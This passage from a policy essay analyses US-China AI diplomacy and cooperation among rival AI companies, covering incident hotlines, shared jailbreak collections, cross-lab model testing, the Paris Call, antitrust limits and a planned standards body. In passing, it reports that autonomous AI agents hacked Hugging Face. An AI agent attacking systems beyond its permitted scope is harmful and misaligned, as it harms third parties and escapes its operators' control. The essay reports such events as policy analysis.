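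An agreed rule on distillation could make a future pause easier to monitor, because a follower that gets fewer of the leader's ideas takes longer to catch up. But the two governments would first have to agree on what distillation has already taken place, and American officials who suspect theft will be careful about what they reveal when the two sides exchange testing methods.

On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centers, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing hardware. Bessent said afterwards that the most advanced chip China could buy under license was still Nvidia's H200, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them. Lee said in May that Beijing had slowed earlier purchases because officials disagreed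 about depending on American technology. If that is still true, offering to sell more H200s may not persuade China to show much restraint.

At the APEC meeting, Trump also opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi had called for shared international rules and technical standards in July. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts an American worry about innovation with a Chinese emphasis on human control.

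The contrast may overstate China's willingness to hold back. Lim and Kok report that Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. Trump's opposition to global rules does not rule out a deal between two countries, but in September he was also reluctant to add guardrails that might weaken American leadership.

### How does the record compare with the four conditions?

**Continuing dealings** are the condition the two countries come closest to meeting. Their leaders met in May, September and November, and expect to meet again in December. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a research institute in Beijing, told the Associated Press that regular contact between officials could make the relationship more durable than personal diplomacy alone would.

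Cooperation on AI between the United States and China still depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the last change of president was followed by a long gap in the AI talks. The current trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027.

Linking AI to trade can help or hurt. Suppose that breaking an AI agreement would also end trade benefits worth 0.2 per round on Gan's scale:

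1. Mutual restraint is then worth 2.7 instead of 2.5.
2. A breakout is worth 3.4 in the round when it happens, because the trade benefits have not yet stopped.
3. A race is still worth 1.0, so the cheating threshold falls from 0.32 to 0.7 / 2.4, or 0.29.

But a quarrel over tariffs or Taiwan could then end cooperation on AI even if both sides had kept their promises.

**Limits on aggressive capabilities.** The military understanding would restrict how armed forces use AI but not what they can build, so it does little to reduce the value of a breakout. A country that reached superintelligence first could still dominate its rival while keeping a human in charge of every major attack.

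The temptation to break this promise is also greater than it was with nuclear weapons, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. The victim of a breach would probably learn of it only after an attack, if at all, as with any limit on how AI is used.

The record is weakest on clarity. In July 2026, according to Lim and Kok, about 700 autonomous OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Whether the United States would have had to warn China depends on which of Bessent's descriptions applies. In September, he spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, which might not have included this one. In November, he spoke of serious incidents involving either side's models, which probably would have. If Washington relied on the September wording and stayed silent, Beijing could cite the November wording and accuse it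 of concealment.

The steps so far are small, though they show some sign of growing. If Bessent's account is right, the two countries have gone from a statement about nuclear weapons to one about major military actions in general. But neither promise has produced a visible record of compliance that either side could use as the basis for a larger one.

### First steps or empty promises?

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is hopeful about the alert system. He told Lim and Kok that it could become the first US-China mechanism designed for an AI crisis, and that the two countries need only recognize their shared vulnerabilities to make it work, without first building strategic trust. Named contacts and agreed categories of incident would help each side find out what had happened before assuming the worst. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly argue that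 the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency occurs.

Past experience gives reason to doubt that an AI channel would work. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which Washington called an accident, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. An AI channel has a further weakness, because a government may have to use it to admit its own failure. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore considers the system an easily achievable confidence-building measure, but questions whether the two sides will use it well. He also notes that it leaves out the companies, which would often be the first to know of an incident, and expects it to do little to reduce competition.

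Both readings fit the record so far, because the promises have required almost nothing of either government. A government that intended to go further would have made them, but so would one that wanted only a successful summit. Better evidence would be actions that the second kind of government would probably avoid.

Suppose an observer starts out thinking the two readings equally likely. The percentages here are only illustrative.

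- Serious governments would hold a scheduled meeting 90% of the time, and the others 60%. A meeting then raises the chance that they are serious from 50% to 60%. A missed one lowers it to 20%.
- Serious governments would promptly report an embarrassing incident 60% of the time, and the others 10%. A report then raises the chance to 86%.

It therefore matters whether the November dialogue took place, but holding it would not prove much. The signs below would be more informative.

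| What to watch | If these are first steps | If the promises are symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | Technical officials meet between summits and agree on definitions | Leaders mention AI only when they meet |
| The incident channel | Both sides name contacts, run drills and report failures the other had not noticed | Each learns of the other's incidents from the news |
| The military understanding | Both publish the same text and explain "major" and "involved" | It remains a remark in an interview |
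| The next commitment | Each side gives up something useful, such as secrecy about its large data centers | The leaders issue another general statement |

Even the signs in the middle column would show only that the two governments take seriously the risk of accidents that could harm both countries, not that they would keep to a limit on AI development.

The next opportunity for progress on AI is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year. They already have tariff cuts and the expiring trade truce to discuss there. A joint text on military AI, or a date for the next meeting of technical officials, would be a modest advance on Shenzhen.

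## What have competing AI companies managed to do together?

Competing AI companies have warned each other about security flaws, tested each other's models and jointly withheld a dangerous discovery. None of their published agreements commits any of them to slowing its AI development.

### How companies differ from states

An agreement between AI companies doesn't have to be entirely self-enforcing if a government is willing to back it. A court can enforce a contract between two American AI companies, and a legislature can impose the same limit on all of them. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California announced proposals in November 2026 for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories.

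Staff also move between AI companies, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. This makes a breakout harder to hide, though departing employees also carry ideas to competitors. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A company that wanted to cheat on a pause would need many employees like these to stay quiet.

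Customers and investors may desert a company after a serious accident, but they also reward whichever company has the best model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, and those shareholders would bear much of the cost of a pause.

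The other large difference is antitrust law, which may prohibit two companies from agreeing to limit what they sell, whereas two governments may lawfully agree to limit an arms race.

### Sharing flaws through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in their models' safeguards, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes.

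Each member reveals some of its own weaknesses to competitors. The risk is modest because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, so the competitors usually have the same problem to fix. A member can test a reported flaw on its own models, but it cannot tell what the others have withheld.

The Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, lists collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) among the material shared. It says the exchange has helped members make their systems safer, but gives no figures. The Forum also plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership.

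The Forum says such sharing depends heavily on trust, since companies hold back if they fear fines, lawsuits or lost business. It mostly responded by reducing the need for trust, keeping the subject narrow and restricting what recipients may do with the information.

### Testing a competitor's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies published their results on August 27. The models were already publicly available, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) notes, so neither company exposed unreleased work. Both relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

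Both companies' models showed weaknesses. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable to simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors low but made them less useful.

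Other researchers could repeat much of this work, so a company that exaggerated a competitor's faults risked being caught. OpenAI said its newer model, GPT-5, had improved in several of the areas tested, but GPT-5 was already on sale, so the improvements cannot be credited to the exercise.

The companies did this during a dispute. Wired reported that in early August Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude for breaking Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for safety tests.

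### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.

Some of these promises could be expensive to keep, but the wording allows signers to do little. Developers will support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signers agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with warnings about serious incidents. The declaration sets no deadlines and, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, no shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

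The published copies of the Paris declaration differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, and says the declaration remains open to others. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one company, Sakana AI. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian copy does not.

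Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although Google and Meta belong to the Frontier Model Forum. A month later, the main visible result is the growing list of countries. Only a published evaluation or a reported incident will show whether the companies are doing anything they would not have done anyway.

### Withholding a discovery about cryptography

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Both companies told the American government first and consulted it about what to publish and when.

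The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery and restricting access to the findings. By doing so, they give up scientific credit and some publicity. They also moved up their own switch to newer cryptographic standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Anyone who connects to a company's public servers can see which kinds of encryption they offer. But outsiders can't confirm who has seen the findings, or whether the companies' commercial and internal models now refuse to help develop similar attacks, as the statement promises.

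The American government referred to the discoveries in a December 2 announcement urging a faster move to the new standards. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) took the companies' statement as a strong sign that a general collapse of cryptography was not imminent.

This is the most impressive of the four cases, but the incentives were unusually favorable to cooperation. Publishing an attack would have endangered both companies' own systems and customers, and neither could sell the discovery openly. The companies cooperated on what to disclose but continued the research, arguing that adversaries could make the same discoveries anyway.

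### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Telling rivals about a security flaw is fairly safe legally, and American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to break antitrust law. Agreeing to delay better products is much riskier, because it deprives customers of something they would have paid for.

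A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the defense that competition itself was harmful.

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that coordinating the pace of AI development would require an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman also promised to match a commitment by Anthropic on outside evaluators. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the owner of Grok, over an alleged pact to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements.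 *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (ABC15, 2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers.

A lawsuit is only an accusation, but it shows why companies might avoid telling each other precisely what they will do if a competitor does the same. The more precise these statements are, the more they look like an agreement.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to permit a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) also call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. By contrast, an essay in Lawfare argues that legal uncertainty already discourages safety work and that policymakers could protect it more clearly.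 The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of contributors whether existing law already permits genuine safety cooperation or whether it needs special protection.

Both worries are reasonable. A narrow exemption for a published, supervised limit would be easier to defend than a broad one. The Defense Production Act is a precedent. It lets the president approve some agreements between competitors and gives those who follow them a defense against antitrust suits. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Congress could also order every developer to keep to the same limit, so the companies would not need an agreement.

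### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A company acting alone can still make its conduct depend on what its competitors do. The leading companies do this in their safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they will apply as models become more dangerous.

| Company and framework | What it may do if others lack comparable safeguards | Limits on that response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | Continue development that it would want the whole industry to restrict | Aims to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, and to delay if it leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe |
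| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Lower the safeguards it requires for the capability in question | Must confirm what the rival did, announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | Decline to adopt some of its own protocols | No specific test for when this applies |

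Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause if its safeguards were not ready. The company dropped that commitment in 2026, partly because it thought pausing by itself would achieve little while competitors carried on.

Such clauses can support reciprocity. If a company knows that competitors will match any cut in its safeguards, it cannot expect to gain customers for long by cutting them. But the retaliation also harms the public, whereas a price war at least benefits customers.

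The clauses can also let every company lower its safeguards close to the level of the least careful developer. Suppose two companies start with safeguards at level 10, and each follows a rule like OpenAI's. Neither can justify lowering its safeguards by pointing to the other. But if a third developer releases a dangerous model with safeguards at level 2, both may be able to drop to level 3. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but it depends on OpenAI's own judgment.

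That judgment is difficult because each company's contribution can look small. If the first unsafe release creates a 10% chance of disaster and each further one adds two percentage points, four more companies could together raise the risk to 18% while each calls its own addition minor. None of the three frameworks sets out how companies would restore their safeguards together afterwards.

A company can also promise to be more cautious if its rivals are. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. It warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead (TechCentral.ie, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down, and that a pause was impossible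 anyway (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

Two companies that each promise to pause if the other does can both keep their word without ever pausing. To prevent this, they would need to agree on a start date or a rule that the pause begins once every named company has signed. They would also need a way to verify the pause, which does not exist yet for secret research.

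OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This could prevent a reckless race at the end, because the company that is behind would help the leader instead of cutting corners to overtake it. It could also make an early lead more valuable, since the leader would gain a powerful helper.

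The charter lets OpenAI decide whether a competitor qualifies, and a competitor has no obvious way to make OpenAI keep the promise. OpenAI still competes with Anthropic and Google, so neither can safely rely on its help.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American nuclear operators had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. They were motivated by the risk that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them, which Joseph Rees's 1994 study of INPO refers to in its title, *Hostages of Each Other*.

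INPO sent teams, including staff from other operators, to examine each plant. It graded the plants and shared the grades at a private meeting of the chief executives, so those whose plants did poorly were embarrassed in front of the only people who fully understood the grades. Because INPO kept its reports confidential, operators could be more candid with it.

Peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant did not change enough. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and senior executives left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator behind it. Plant safety improved in these years, but regulation also became stricter, so the improvement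 cannot all be attributed to INPO.

OpenAI confirmed on September 15, 2026, that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027. They plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

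*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account by 李, reports that SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. It also reports that the White House had considered a joint public-private regulator, but the idea stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected. The White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. In July, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, which made the work seem more urgent, much as the Three Mile Island accident had for nuclear operators.

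The parallel is weaker in two respects. Most American electric companies in 1979 had regional monopolies, so an operator didn't lose customers by helping another. AI companies compete for the same customers, and an inspector could learn how a competitor's best model works. SAFA would also lack a strong regulator behind it. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that SAFA is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). But American law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. SAFA's founders plan to begin without government oversight.

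### What cartels show about cooperation without courts

Cartels are groups of competitors that agree to raise prices or restrict output. They closely parallel mutual restraint between rivals because no court will enforce an illegal cartel's terms, and each member can gain by secretly undercutting the rest.

In *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed a range of studies and found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed quickly and others survived for more than a decade. Cheating ended some of them, but the larger problems were new competitors entering the market and members failing to renegotiate as conditions changed.

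In a later study of international cartels, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to collapse. Retaliation may have caused the collapses, or cartels already in trouble may have been more likely to retaliate.

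If rivals can keep secret bargains for years, a lack of trust need not prevent a pause in AI development. But these findings are otherwise discouraging for AI, which changes faster than most cartelized industries. Chinese developers are like new competitors that a cartel cannot keep out. Cartel members also profit directly from restraint, whereas much of the benefit of a safer pace would go to the public. The evidence is incomplete, because researchers can study only the cartels that came to light.

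### Can companies hold back while foreign rivals stay outside?

The leading companies expect to deal with each other for years, which should discourage cheating. That expectation weakens if one thinks it is about to automate its research and leave the others behind. Their cooperation so far does little to limit aggressive capabilities, because the Forum's agreement and the cryptography statement cover what companies do with dangerous knowledge, not whether they build the systems that produce it.

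Competing AI companies have been clearer in the Forum's narrow categories than in the Paris Call. They have also started small, first sharing flaws, then testing each other's models, and perhaps moving on to common standards. The next step, limiting training, would be a large jump for both companies and governments.

A pause is also less likely to hold as more companies join. If each of two companies has a 90% chance of keeping to it, and their decisions are independent, there is an 81% chance that both will. With five companies, the chance that all will is 59%. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to face SAFA's first evaluations, so even a successful scheme would at first leave out some American competitors. A government could require them by law to take part.

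Foreign rivals are harder to include. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead. By Gan's figures, a follower six months behind would need between just over four months and a year to overtake the leader, depending on the follower's computing power and how much it relies on the leader's ideas.

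A pause of a few months might therefore be safe for the American companies, especially if they agreed to end it once an outsider's models came within a set distance of theirs. Many Chinese developers publish their models, which makes that distance easier to estimate, though a developer could keep a stronger model secret. A pause of several years would need the Chinese government's participation, which companies cannot negotiate themselves. The companies would also need the US government's permission to coordinate on any pause, and the Trump administration has so far been suspicious of the request.
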